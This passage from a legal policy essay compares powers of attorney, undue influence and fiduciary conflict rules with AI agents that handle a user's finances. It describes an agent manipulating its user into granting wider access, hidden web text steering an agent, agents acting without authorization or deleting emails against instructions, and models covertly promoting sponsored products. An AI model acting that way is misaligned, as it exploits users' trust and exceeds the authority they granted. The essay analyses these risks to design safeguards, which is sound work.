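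The judge did not prescribe any questions, but a careful certificate provider would probably see Margaret without Daniel and ask her whom she has chosen, why she chose him and not her daughter, and whether he could sell her house. If she got the last answer wrong, the certificate provider would learn that she misunderstood Daniel's powers, which asking "are you happy?" could not reveal.

Even so, Lieven recognized that a court looks at a certificate only if somebody challenges it, and that in many cases nobody will. A careless certificate may go unnoticed for years. Community Living's *When power of attorney is invalid* describes a man whose LPA was certified by a legal executive in 2009. The Office registered it, and everything seemed in order until 2019, when the manager of his care home raised concerns about his finances. The man had a learning disability. Nobody disputed that he lacked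 the capacity to make an LPA at the time of the case, and his capacity was unlikely to have been different in 2009. In *Approach to retrospective determinations of LPA capacity clarified*, Elliot, the lawyer who acted for the Public Guardian, advises certificate providers to record how they adapted their assessment to the person. A written record would also help an honest agent who has to defend the document ten years later.

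### What registration proves

The official copy that Daniel shows his mother's bank is evidence of what the document contains and that the Office registered it, but not that Margaret understood it. The Office checks that the right people signed in the right order, that no court-appointed deputy already holds conflicting powers, and that the instructions are legally workable. It sends doubtful instructions to the Court of Protection, and made 965 such applications in 2025/26. But the procedure does not require anyone at the Office to speak to Margaret or to ask the certificate provider what she said.

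Anyone can pay the Office to search the register for a named person and will receive all the information it holds on each entry. More conveniently for banks, Margaret or Daniel can generate an access code online that lets the bank view the document. This solves much of the problem of the old photocopy, because the bank can look at the Office's record instead of relying on whatever paper Daniel brings in.

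### Denzil Lush's objection

After registration, Daniel can manage his mother's money for 20 years without filing a report. In August 2017 Denzil Lush, a retired senior judge of the Court of Protection, told the BBC that he would never sign a lasting power of attorney himself. He objected to the lack of transparency about how agents handle money, and thought it safer to let the court appoint a deputy. The Ministry of Justice defended the scheme, citing its safeguards and the Office of the Public Guardian's power to investigate abuse.

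The differences Lush had in mind are real. A deputy must send the Office a yearly report, which staff review. The court can also require a deputy to take out a bond, a kind of insurance that pays if he causes a loss. The Office may demand information from a deputy whenever it has good reason, but it may demand it from an agent under an LPA only if circumstances suggest that he has misbehaved or is about to. Since nobody sees Daniel's accounts, the Office may never learn of such circumstances.

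However, Lush had spent his career on disputes, so he saw few of the families for whom an LPA worked well. A deputy also has drawbacks for Margaret. The court can appoint one only after she has lost capacity, the court makes the final choice of deputy, and she pays supervision fees for as long as the arrangement lasts.

Supervising every agent the way deputies are supervised would be expensive. The Office collected £11.7 million in supervision fees in 2025/26 for a caseload of 66,486, or about £176 a case. If only a tenth of the 10.6 million registered powers were in use, supervising them at that price would cost £187 million a year, more than the Office's entire fee income of about £128 million.

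Random checks would be a cheaper answer to Lush. Checking 1% of registered powers each year at £176 each would cost about £19 million, which would add roughly £12 to the £92 fee. Some of that money would be spent checking powers nobody is using, and Parliament or ministers would have to let the Office demand accounts from agents it doesn't suspect. But agents who knew they might be checked would have a reason to keep honest records, and honest agents would rarely be checked.

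### The Powers of Attorney Act 2023

Parliament has instead concentrated on how LPAs are made. The *Powers of Attorney Act 2023* allows for a digital process and identity checks on the people involved. The register's record of an electronic LPA would be sufficient proof of its contents. According to the Law Society's *Powers of Attorney Act 2023*, more people would be able to object, and those who cannot use the internet could still use a paper process.

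The Act would also let only the principal apply for registration, so Margaret would have to apply while she was still able to. At present, Daniel could register the form years after she signed it, perhaps when she could no longer object.

Almost none of this is in force. The section that lets chartered legal executives certify copies took effect on 18 November 2023, but the other substantive provisions await further regulations. Ridley-Hughes and Hayton, in *Powers of Attorney Act 2023*, reported that these were expected to start in early 2026. But the Act's schedule, *Lasting powers of attorney*, was still labelled "Prospective" in June 2026, and the Office's July report describes continuing work on the design and legislation needed before live testing. In August, people still had to print the form and sign it by hand, according to the government's guide. Identity checks and fully digital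 applications are therefore very unlikely to be in force by December 2026.

The law firm Clarke Willmott reports that some solicitors fear digital LPAs will make fraud easier, and it thinks strict identity checks could help. Such checks would stop a stranger from posing as Daniel, but they wouldn't protect against Daniel if he were dishonest. David Barton, whose parents left him everything, would have passed an identity check because he was their son.

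### Who could certify an AI mandate

The three points of the English certificate would fit Ana's case reasonably well, but the first is harder to apply to an instruction as vague as "run my finances". A certificate provider could still check that she understands what the program can do, and the worst-case list described earlier would give him specific things to ask about. If Ana thought the program could only read her email, when it could also send messages, he would refuse to sign until she had changed the permission or understood it.

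The English exclusions are easy to adapt to AI agents. Nobody who works for the provider or earns a commission from it should certify its customers. A friend who has known Ana for two years might notice that a new boyfriend had talked her into the arrangement, but he may know less about AI agents than she does. A lawyer would understand the word "authority" but might not know what an email login gives access to. The best candidates are probably people who already advise on money or technology, such as accountants and staff at consumer advice charities, and could learn the rest in a day.

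A second AI program that the provider did not control could give Ana a short quiz for a few cents, and might catch many misunderstandings. It would be less reliable at detecting undue pressure, because it could not easily tell whether someone beside her was supplying the answers. It also could not take responsibility for its opinion, whereas in England a person who signs a certificate may later have to explain it to a judge.

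Suppose a professional charges $100 for the half hour it takes to provide a certificate. Requiring one would be unreasonable for the separate account with a $3,700 monthly limit, because Ana can see and stop any loss herself. For full access to $192,000, the fee is about 0.05% of the money at risk, and a sensible rule might require a certificate. The certificate seems most worthwhile when a person wants the program to keep acting after she loses capacity, because she won't be able to correct it then.

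A certificate for software could also go out of date. Daniel will be much the same next year, but Ana's provider may replace the language model or add a feature that lets the program borrow money. Her certificate would describe what she understood before the change. It should not cover any new power, so the program cannot use that power until she has approved it and, where the stakes are high enough, a certificate provider has spoken to her again.

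### A register of agents and a register of grants

The English register records grants of authority. A bank can use it to confirm that Margaret appointed Daniel, but Daniel needed no licence and appears there only because she chose him. Most registers proposed for AI agents list companies or products instead. Senator Warner's draft bill, for example, would make providers register with the Federal Trade Commission. The AI Agent Index, which academic researchers launched in 2025, describes agent products and what their developers disclose about safety.

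British banking already has both kinds of record. Under open banking rules, a company must register with the Financial Conduct Authority or get its authorization before connecting to customers' accounts, and the regulator publishes a list of these companies. The large banks also show each customer which companies she has connected to her accounts and let her disconnect them.

The distinction matters if Ana cancels her subscription in March and the program tries to make a payment in April. The provider is still a registered company, so a register of agents would give the bank no reason to refuse. Only a record of Ana's grants would show that she had withdrawn her permission. But a record of grants is not enough by itself, because it might show that Ana authorized "agent 4471" without identifying the company she should sue if the agent empties her account.

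The signed delegation token that South and colleagues propose would prove that Ana gave the permission. The bank would have to check an up-to-date record each time to learn whether the permission was still in force, much as it can with the access code for an English lasting power of attorney.

### Privacy and delay

A public register of AI grants would help thieves. If anyone could look up Ana and learn that a program pays her bills, a con man would know where to send a false invoice. Even a careful office leaks information, and the Office of the Public Guardian recorded 2,476 information losses and security breaches in 2025/26, although it judged none serious enough to report to the data protection regulator.

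The access code is a better model than the open search. Each bank or pension company could keep the record of what Ana has authorized there and show it only to her, the program and anyone she gives a code. No single database would then list everything she has authorized. But she would have to visit several websites to see all her grants, so her provider should also give her one combined list.

Waiting 45 working days is tolerable for a document that may last 20 years, especially if the principal makes it well before she needs it. The same wait would make registration useless for the monthly payment mandates that Ana might sign under AP2, because each would expire before the Office had registered it. Software can record a grant in seconds, but no one would then have time to object.

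Ana could keep some of that protection by naming her sister as a person to notify. Before the program gained full access to Ana's savings, her sister would get a message and the bank would wait two days. Her sister could not block the grant, but she could call Ana and ask whether she meant it, which may also be the most useful thing the people on Margaret's list can do. Ana's ordinary payments would go through without a wait or a message, so her sister would not see her everyday spending.

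## Checking that the agent did not procure its own authority

If Ana's sister asks why the program needs access to Ana's savings, Ana may answer that the program suggested it. Ana understood the request and clicked the button herself, so a test of her understanding would find no problem. But under the doctrine of undue influence, a court can undo a transaction that someone understood if another person got her to agree by misusing his influence over her.

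Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, an agent's duties begin only when the agent accepts the role. While a son is persuading his mother to sign a power of attorney naming him as her agent, her main protection is therefore the rules on fraud and undue influence.

### Pressure and trust

The leading English case is *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), known as *Etridge (No 2)*. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided eight appeals together. In each, a wife had offered her share of the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his company, and later said he had used undue influence to get her signature.

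Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all the other judges supported, described two kinds of misconduct. The first is open pressure, such as an unlawful threat. The second arises when one person trusts another to look after her affairs and he puts his own interests first. He might do this without threatening her or even arguing, because she is used to agreeing with him.

Ordinary persuasion remains lawful. Lord Nicholls would excuse a husband for exaggerating his business's prospects somewhat, but not for inaccurately describing what his wife was signing.

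The second kind of influence leaves little evidence, because it happens in private. A court may therefore infer it from two facts:

1. The person complaining trusted the other with her financial affairs, or he had gained some other power over her.
2. The transaction calls for an explanation, because the ordinary motives of people in that relationship do not account for it.

Once she proves both, he has to produce evidence that she decided freely. Lawyers call this a presumption of undue influence. The judge still weighs all the evidence at the end. In *Bainbrigge v Browne* (1881), a father short of money had persuaded his inexperienced children to put up their future inheritance as security for his mortgage debts. Nobody could prove that he had pressed them, but he never came to court to explain himself, so the children won.

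The second fact limits the rule. Without it, a child who gave her father a birthday present could demand it back. The worse the transaction is for her, the stronger his explanation has to be.

In a few relationships, including solicitor and client or doctor and patient, the law presumes the influence and allows no evidence against it. The client still has to show that the transaction calls for an explanation. Marriage is not one of these relationships. The Lords, who dismissed Mrs Etridge's appeal, also thought that a wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts does not normally need explaining, because the couple usually depend on the same income.

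American courts also look beyond fixed categories, and Boxx describes cases in which judges imposed fiduciary duties because of the facts of a relationship. In *Moses v. Diocese of Colorado* (1993), a bishop's superior position and power over a woman were enough to support such a finding. In *Nicholson v. Rose* (1980), a California court held that a minister had breached a fiduciary duty where a "confidential relationship" existed. But in 1998 a New York court refused, on grounds of religious freedom, to examine a priest's relationship with a parishioner. Boxx calls the result a patchwork, which makes it hard to predict how a court would treat a new kind of relationship.

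### A son who arranges his own power

Suppose Daniel has paid his mother Margaret's bills for three years. He downloads the form for a lasting power of attorney, names himself as the only agent, fills in the rest and drives her to the appointment where she signs it.

Margaret could easily prove that she trusted Daniel with her money, but it is harder to decide whether the document calls for an explanation. A widow who appoints the son who already pays her bills is doing what most families would expect, even if he fills in the form for her. The document would call for an explanation if Daniel had added a clause that let him make large gifts to himself, or if Margaret had always said that he and his sister should act together. He chose the wording, so he should have to explain anything unusual in it. His best evidence would be testimony from a lawyer who had discussed that clause with Margaret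 while he was out of the room.

A power of attorney also differs from a gift because Margaret loses nothing on the day she signs. A court should therefore consider what the document allows Daniel to do later, because it would miss the danger if it looked only for an immediate loss.

According to Boxx, the first American model statute on durable powers, in 1964, required the principal to sign before a judge, who had to approve the document. The drafters hoped the judge would know her. The judge could also have asked whose idea the power was, but later model statutes dropped the requirement.

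### What independent advice has to cover

Most of *Etridge* is about the bank. A bank that lends against a wife's home may lose its security if her husband used undue influence and the bank did nothing to reduce that risk. The House of Lords wanted a rule that banks could apply without investigating anyone's marriage. Whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, the bank should write to her directly and ask her to choose a solicitor. It should explain that the purpose of this advice is that, once she has signed, she should not be able to dispute that the documents bind her. It should send the solicitor details of the husband's borrowing, pass on any suspicion that he has misled her, and wait for written confirmation that the solicitor has advised her.

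The solicitor should meet the wife without her husband and use plain language. Lord Nicholls set out the minimum to cover:

- what the documents mean in practice, including that she could lose her home or become bankrupt;
- how serious the risk is, given the size of the loan, what she and her husband own, and the bank's freedom to lend more without asking her;
- that the decision is hers alone;
- whether she wants to go ahead, or would prefer the solicitor to negotiate, for example for a lower limit on what she could owe.

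The wife's solicitor cannot veto a foolish deal, but should stop acting for her if someone is obviously and grievously wronging her. Lord Nicholls refused to make solicitors confirm that there had been no undue influence, because he thought the necessary questions would offend most wives, cost too much and settle little. Yet an English certificate provider, who may be a friend with no training, has to confirm almost exactly that about a lasting power of attorney.

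Advice can also fail when a woman understands every risk but signs because she cannot refuse her husband. The wives' lawyers told the Lords that the existing system was a charade. The Law Society's *Undue influence*, a note for English solicitors, reports that many negligence claims have arisen because solicitors treated the advice as little more than a formality.

The UK Supreme Court has since clarified when a bank must act, in *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025). A couple had remortgaged their home for £384,000, and the bank knew that £39,500 of this, about a tenth, would pay off the man's car loan and credit card. The trial judge found that he had used undue influence, but three courts let the bank enforce the mortgage because the loan looked like joint borrowing. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed them, holding that a bank must follow the *Etridge* steps if more than a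 trivial part of a couple's loan pays off one partner's own debts. The bank can check this from the loan application.

### When the program asks for more

Anthony Marshall used his existing power of attorney to hire the lawyer who changed his mother's will. An AI agent that asks for wider access is in a similar position, because its user already relies on it.

Suppose Ana starts with the separate account that holds $3,700. Two months later, the program sends her a long message explaining that her $180,000 in savings earns 1% a year but could earn 4%, which is $5,400 a year more, and that the program could fix this if she gave it access. Ana agrees, but the message did not mention that the program would use a fund that pays the program's provider 0.5%, or $900 a year.

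The message put no open pressure on her. If it had falsely warned that her bills would go unpaid unless she agreed, that warning alone would have been grounds for complaint.

Whether Ana's reliance on the program counts as a relationship of trust is much less certain. In her favour, the Lords asked how much trust one party had placed in the other, not what kind of relationship they had, and Ana lets the program handle her bills and rarely checks them. Against her, they also said that customers do not normally have a relationship of trust with their bank, and the provider will argue that it is no closer to Ana than her bank is. She may trust the program without thinking about the company behind it. *Etridge*, *Waller-Edwards* and the American cases cited earlier all concern influence between people, and whether trust in an AI assistant can count appears to be an open question in both countries.

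Ana would also have to show whose influence it was. If the provider instructed the program to promote the fund, the influence is the provider's. If an outsider hid text in a web page that made the program request more access, the outsider is to blame, though the provider might still be liable for weak security. The case is harder if the program learned the behaviour in training without anyone intending it. Lord Nicholls said that undue influence means someone has misused influence, and the provider would reply that nobody did. That defence would be weaker if customers had complained and the provider had kept the commission anyway.

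The transaction itself seems to call for an explanation, because a program that pays bills needs access to a current account but not to $180,000 in savings. The provider also gains more than the $900. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that companies can use the data their agents collect for advertising and product design. Their example is Amazon's "Buy for Me", which buys from other shops without the customer leaving Amazon's app, so Amazon can learn what she buys from its competitors. They add that users routinely grant agents far more access than any one task requires.

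Wide access might also reveal who is easiest to persuade. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that an agent could infer cognitive decline or financial distress from data it gathered for other purposes. *Etridge* covers the exploitation of vulnerable people as well as the abuse of trust, so a provider that used such information to time its requests for authority would be in a much weaker legal position.

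### How persuasive AI systems are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite debaters, who had prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000, raised agreement 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. AI systems raised it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

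In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7p, and the AI system by about 21p.

The AI systems seem to have an advantage because they write more. Their replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters, and contained many more factual claims. When the researchers limited the systems to human length and speed, the systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims, which were about as persuasive as true ones.

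When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A permission granted under such an effect can outlast it. By next spring Ana may have forgotten why she agreed, but the program will still have access to her savings unless the permission has an end date.

These experiments measured how well AI systems persuade people when told to. They did not test whether the systems try to gain authority, and no participant was deciding whether to give an AI agent access to a bank account. Participants also did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, whereas Ana does.

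*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about trust from 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when they wrote the paper. The researchers used AI classifiers to analyse the conversations. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential for "action distortion", the researchers' term for handing over personal decisions that depend on one's own values. Some users told the assistant "you know better than me" or asked permission for basic decisions, including financial ones.

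In most of these cases, the users had asked for direction themselves. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for this sort of harm got a higher share of positive ratings than usual, so a company that trains its models on customers' ratings could unintentionally encourage dependence.

These figures suggest that a small share of users trust an assistant deeply enough to resemble the people in the undue influence cases. Ana, who is just bored by paperwork, is probably not one of them. The study's main measures don't record whether the assistant asked for more access, and the researchers couldn't track a user's growing reliance over months because they looked at single conversations.

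Some AI agents go beyond what their users have allowed. Genasci Smith and colleagues cite an August 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute, in which agents took unauthorized actions in 19 of 122 test cases, and the case of a researcher whose agent deleted her emails after she had told it to wait for her approval. Those agents acted without permission, so showing that an agent talked its user into giving permission would require different evidence.

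In a simple, direct test, researchers could give an assistant a task that needs only one bank account and count how often it asks for access to a second. They could then repeat the test after telling the assistant that its provider earns more from wider access.

### Letting the program ask without letting it argue

The program would be much less useful if it could never ask for more authority, though banning such requests would be the simplest safeguard. When Ana's boiler breaks, she wants to be told that the $1,200 repair is over the limit, as an honest human agent would tell her. If the program had to stay silent, she might not find out until the house got cold, and then give the program her full login to prevent a repeat.

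A narrower ban would meet this objection. The program could report a task it could not finish and request Ana's approval for that task alone. Fixed code would write the request, showing the payee, the amount and the limit that blocked the task. The program could not propose a permanent increase to the limit. If Ana wanted one, she would change the setting herself.

Hackenburg and colleagues' results support keeping such requests short, but they also show that short messages can persuade. Even when limited to human message length and speed, the AI systems shifted opinions about as much as the coached debaters, who shifted them by almost 10 points.

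Under this rule, the program could still tell Ana that her savings earn only 1% while other accounts pay 4%. She could then move the money herself.

The provider might try to get around the ban by setting the starting limits so low that the program keeps failing until Ana gives in. It could also email the sales message under its own name. The ban would therefore have to cover the provider's marketing to existing customers, and a regulator should be able to see how many requests the average customer receives.

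### Advice from someone with nothing to gain

When Ana gives the program access to her savings, her bank could follow a version of the *Etridge* steps. It should contact her through its own app, because the program can read her email and might answer for her. An adviser would then explain what she could lose, whether the provider can change what the program does without asking her, and whether a smaller permission, such as viewing the savings without moving them, would be enough.

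The bank needs a simple rule for when to do this. As in *Waller-Edwards*, it could check the request itself, here to see whether a program is about to get lasting access to an account that the program could not use before. The bank cannot tell how much Ana trusts the program, and it probably doesn't know about the commission.

The adviser should have no connection with the provider, which rules out a second AI program from the same company. A competitor's program might advise Ana to refuse because the competitor wants her as a customer. Lord Nicholls did allow the husband's solicitor to advise the wife as well, to save money, but that solicitor owes her professional duties when he does so, whereas the provider's software has no such duties to Ana.

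Like a certificate, this advice is worth a $100 fee for the $180,000, but not each time Ana raises her monthly limit by $300.

### Making the provider prove consent

Another safeguard would apply after something has gone wrong. If the program suggested the wider permission and the provider gained from it, the provider would have to prove that Ana agreed freely. She would no longer need to persuade a judge that trust in software counts. A legislature would probably have to create this rule, since it goes further than *Etridge*.

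Besides its logs of the conversation, the provider may have records of how it chose the wording of its request. Suppose it tested two messages on its customers, and 10% agreed after a plain request but 40% after a long one about missed earnings. Advertisers routinely run tests like this, so the result alone would not prove undue influence. But the provider should have to explain what customers needed to know that only the longer message told them.

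Ana's click should not be enough evidence, because she would have clicked whether or not the program had misled her. A sentence in the terms of service stating that she consents freely would add nothing. Better evidence would be that she raised the idea herself, that the provider told her about the $900, or that an unconnected adviser had spoken to her. As in *Etridge*, the provider should need stronger evidence when more is at stake, so raising the limit from $3,700 to $4,000 would need very little evidence.

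This rule has drawbacks. Providers would keep more of their customers' private conversations to defend themselves. Customers could also abuse the rule. Ana could keep the profit if the fund rose but claim that she had never freely agreed if it fell. A court should therefore judge her consent by what she knew when she gave it. A deadline for objecting, say a year after she learned of the commission, would stop her from waiting to see how the fund performed.

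## Disclosing conflicts of interest and obtaining consent

Ana can agree to a proposal freely and still not know who profits from it. Suppose the program, which can still spend only $3,700 a month, suggests Fernhill, a financial coaching service that offers a monthly call with a human adviser for $220 a month. Fernhill and the program's provider have the same owner, and Fernhill pays the provider $66 of each month's fee. An unconnected company, Alder, offers a similar call for $140 and pays the provider nothing.

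The spending limit would not prevent this purchase. The subscription would raise Ana's usual bills from $3,400 to $3,620, and from the second month it would look like any other bill. Her protection depends on what the provider must tell her before she agrees.

### The duties of loyalty

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) has five sections on loyalty. Section 8.01 states the general duty to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the agency. The other four forbid particular kinds of conduct, and Tom, who orders the wine for Rosa's restaurant, could violate any of them.

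| Section | The agent must not | Tom breaks the rule if |
|---|---|---|
| 8.02 | Take a material benefit from a third party through his position | The wine merchant pays him $50 for each order |
| 8.03 | Deal with the principal as the other party, or on that party's behalf | He buys his own old van for the restaurant |
| 8.04 | Compete with the principal or help her competitors | He runs a rival restaurant on his days off |
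| 8.05 | Use her property or confidential information for himself or others | He sells her customer list |

Tom can break section 8.02 without costing Rosa anything. Tom may not keep the $50 even if the merchant's wine is the best and cheapest in town. Rosa can't easily check whether the money affected his choice, so a rule that applied only when she was harmed would be hard for her to use.

### When consent is valid

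Rosa can permit any of this. To obtain her consent under section 8.06, Tom must act in good faith, deal fairly with her, and disclose the material facts, meaning those he knows or should know would reasonably affect her judgment. Her consent must concern a specific transaction, or a specified type of transaction that is likely to come up in the ordinary course of the work.

If Rosa tells Tom he may keep sample bottles worth up to $30, she has consented to a type of benefit she can easily picture. If she instead signs a note allowing him to "benefit from his position in any way", the note fails because it doesn't specify any type of transaction and because she signed it without knowing about the $50 payments. A clause in which Ana waives "all conflicts of interest" has both defects.

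The words "should know" matter for software because the language model that recommends Fernhill may have no information about the $66. But the provider signed the contract, so it could not claim not to know about the $66 if a court treated it as Ana's agent.

Providers could benefit from one exception, which lets an agent leave out facts that the principal has shown she already knows or does not wish to know. Ana hates paperwork, so a provider could offer her a setting called "skip the details" and later argue that she had chosen not to hear about the $66. That argument should fail if she only meant to avoid long product descriptions. The provider would still have to act in good faith, and Ana would have to consent to something specific.

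The Uniform Act allows a power of attorney to drop the duty of loyalty. Even then, an agent who knowingly bought the principal an overpriced service for his own profit would probably breach the duties that the document cannot remove.

### Relatives and companies

Suppose a daughter manages her mother's money and expects to inherit her mother's house. She spends $9,000 of the money on a new roof for the house, which keeps her mother dry and also makes the inheritance more valuable. American common law traditionally required an agent to act solely for the principal's benefit, so the daughter's own interest could count against her.

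Under section 114(d) of the Uniform Act, an agent who acts with care, competence and diligence for the principal's best interest is not liable solely because the agent also benefits or has a conflicting interest. NCCUSL took the idea from statutes in California, Illinois and Indiana. It explains in its comments that most agents are relatives, whose conflicts come from shared property or an expected inheritance.

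This reason doesn't apply to Ana's provider. The daughter was an heir before she became an agent, and her mother knew it. The provider chose to sign a contract with Fernhill and could end it, and Ana may not know the contract exists.

Section 114(d) is worded more broadly than its purpose requires, since it covers any agent under a power of attorney, including a company. But a company relying on it would have to show that it had acted carefully and in the principal's best interest, which would be difficult with Alder charging $80 a month less. Under section 114(e), a court would also consider any special expertise the company had claimed to win the customer.

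The provider would have a better argument if Fernhill were the cheapest service available, because a strict rule might then push it to recommend a worse one to avoid a conflict. But it could solve that problem by telling Ana about the shared ownership and asking for her consent.

### A hidden commission on a used car

The UK Supreme Court ruled in *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025) on the claims of three customers who had bought cars on credit. One of the claims was *Johnson v FirstRand Bank*. Johnson, a factory supervisor buying his first car in 2017, chose a second-hand Suzuki from a dealer in Cardiff for £6,499. The dealer arranged for him to borrow £6,399 from FirstRand, which paid the dealer £1,650.95 for the introduction.

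Johnson signed, but did not read, a document stating that the dealer "may receive a commission" and offered products from "a select panel of lenders". The document did not disclose the amount of the commission or the dealer's agreement to offer all its business to FirstRand first.

The Court of Appeal had ruled for all three customers in October 2024 because it found that the dealers owed them a fiduciary duty when looking for loans. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a fiduciary duty arises when someone undertakes, in words or by conduct, to act for another person and put their own interests aside. The customer's trust or vulnerability does not create the duty. The judges compared the dealer to a wine waiter, whose advice a diner may trust while understanding that the waiter works for the restaurant.

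The dealers were trying to sell cars from start to finish. If a customer rejected the loan, the dealer might lose the sale or have to lower the price, so the judges refused to treat the search for a loan as a separate stage in which dealer and customer were on the same side. The dealers also had no authority to commit their customers to a loan. Another of the three, a postman named Wrench, testified that his dealers had promised to find him the best rate or terms, but the judges held that such a promise was not an undertaking to act unselfishly.

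Peter Watts of the University of Auckland finds both the loyalty argument and the comparison with a wine waiter unconvincing. The comparison does seem weak in Johnson's case, because a diner knows that the restaurant profits from the wine, but few people buying a first car would guess that a quarter of the loan amount was going to the dealer.

Johnson still recovered the amount of the commission plus interest from FirstRand under the Consumer Credit Act 1974. The Act lets a court intervene when the relationship between a lender and a borrower is unfair, and the lender has to prove that it was fair. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025), failing to disclose a commission is not necessarily enough to make the relationship unfair. But this commission equalled 55% of what Johnson paid in interest and fees, and the paperwork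 gave the false impression that the dealer was choosing freely among lenders. Johnson's failure to read the documents counted against him, though not heavily, because he was commercially unsophisticated and the relevant statements were not prominent.

The law firm CMS's *Secret commissions* reports that, after the judgment, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator, planned to consult on a compensation scheme for other motor finance customers. British buyers finance around two million vehicles a year.

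### What became of half-disclosed commissions

English judges had previously allowed a middle position between a secret commission and one the client had given informed consent to. In *Hurstanger v Wilson* (2007), borrowers had signed a document stating that the lender paid commission to brokers "in certain circumstances". The lender paid their broker £240. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a bribe, because the borrowers had been warned and the commission was no longer secret. But they had not given informed consent, so the lender had to compensate them for the £240.

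The Supreme Court rejected this distinction. If an agent owes a fiduciary duty, only full disclosure of the material facts and the principal's informed consent can excuse a commission, whether she sues for bribery or for breach of the duty. Whoever paid or received the commission must prove the disclosure, and a hint that might prompt her to ask is not enough. The court also held that *Wood v Commercial First Business*, a later Court of Appeal decision, was wrong to allow bribery claims where there was no fiduciary duty.

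These rulings require fuller disclosure but entitle fewer people to it. Because the dealers were not fiduciaries, the judges did not decide whether the customers' own documents disclosed enough.

### A duty to disclose needs a relationship first

The British decision does not bind American courts, but Ana's provider could use the same reasoning to argue that it owes her no loyalty and therefore no explanation of the $66.

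Ana could fairly reply that her program can commit her to a purchase, which a car dealer could not do, and that she pays the provider to look after her bills, while Johnson's dealer was mainly selling him a car. The judges accepted that the outcome might be different for a service that makes sense only if the person providing it puts his own interests aside, and managing someone's money is plausibly such a service. Mortgage brokers raise a similar question because finding a loan is their whole service. Finch (2026), in *Fiduciary duties and mortgage brokers post-Hopcraft v Close Brothers*, considers what the ruling could mean for them.

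In the car cases, the judges thought that telling customers about a possible commission without asking for their consent counted against finding a fiduciary duty, because a fiduciary would have had to ask. A vague notice about "compensation from partners" might therefore be the provider's best evidence that it had no fiduciary duty, even if the notice discloses too little to satisfy one.

A regulator can avoid this argument by requiring disclosure directly. FCA rules require car dealers to disclose a commission that could affect their impartiality or the customer's decision, whether or not the dealers are fiduciaries. A similar rule for AI agents would be more modest than making their providers fiduciaries, and Ana could rely on it without first proving what kind of relationship she had with the provider.

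### Conflicts an AI agent can carry

Fernhill's $66 is a commission. Even without a commission, the provider would have a reason to favor its own group's services, because their common owner profits from each sale.

Advertising creates a conflict of interest when a company pays for a mention of its product, whether or not Ana buys it. *AdSteer* (2026) describes a method for working advertisements into a language model's answers. A model writes by scoring possible next words, or parts of words, and choosing among them. The method adjusts these scores to favor sponsored content, and a separate control turns the adjustment on and off. The paper presents this as a way to fund AI services without making the answers worse. But Ana would see no separate advertisement that she could ignore, and an auditor who read only the system prompt might find no trace of the advertising.

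A provider can also influence Ana's choice through the questions its program asks. If the program asks whether she would like to talk to a human adviser but never asks what she can afford, Fernhill will look like a better match than it is. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this kind of steering in a simulation without human participants.

Data collection creates a conflict of interest because the information that helps the program serve Ana also helps the provider sell to her. If the provider offers her a $220 subscription because her bank records show that she has $600 to spare each month, it is using her confidential information for its own purposes. Section 8.05 would forbid this unless she consented.

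Finally, one provider may serve both sides of a deal. Suppose the plumber who quotes $1,200 for Ana's boiler repair uses an AI agent from the same company as Ana's, and has told it he would accept $900. Under section 8.06(2), an agent for both sides must tell each side about the other and disclose the facts that would reasonably affect their judgment. Ana would want to know about the $900, but revealing it would break the plumber's confidence. The provider should keep the two agents' information separate and tell both customers that it supplies the other side. If it cannot keep the information separate, it should not let the agents negotiate with each other.

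### Experiments with sponsored recommendations

Wu and colleagues' tests, described earlier, examined what models recommend, while *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured what people choose. The researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book from a catalog of 5,495 titles, using either a search engine or a chat with one of five leading AI models. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

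| How participants found books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat that showed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with a model told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with a model told to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

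The accuracy figure counts anyone who noticed no bias as zero. Switching from search to chat made little difference by itself. The large increase came when the researchers told the models to persuade, and it was similar for all five models.

The labels and warning lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had planned for enough participants to detect a difference of about ten points, so there may have been a smaller effect that the study could not confirm. Even so, more than half of the people who saw the labels and warning chose a sponsored book.

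The models praised sponsored books at length, and they added caveats about the other books or described them without enthusiasm. The caveats and unenthusiastic descriptions had the strongest statistical association with people choosing a sponsored book. The researchers did not vary the tactics separately, so they cannot be sure which ones caused the choices.

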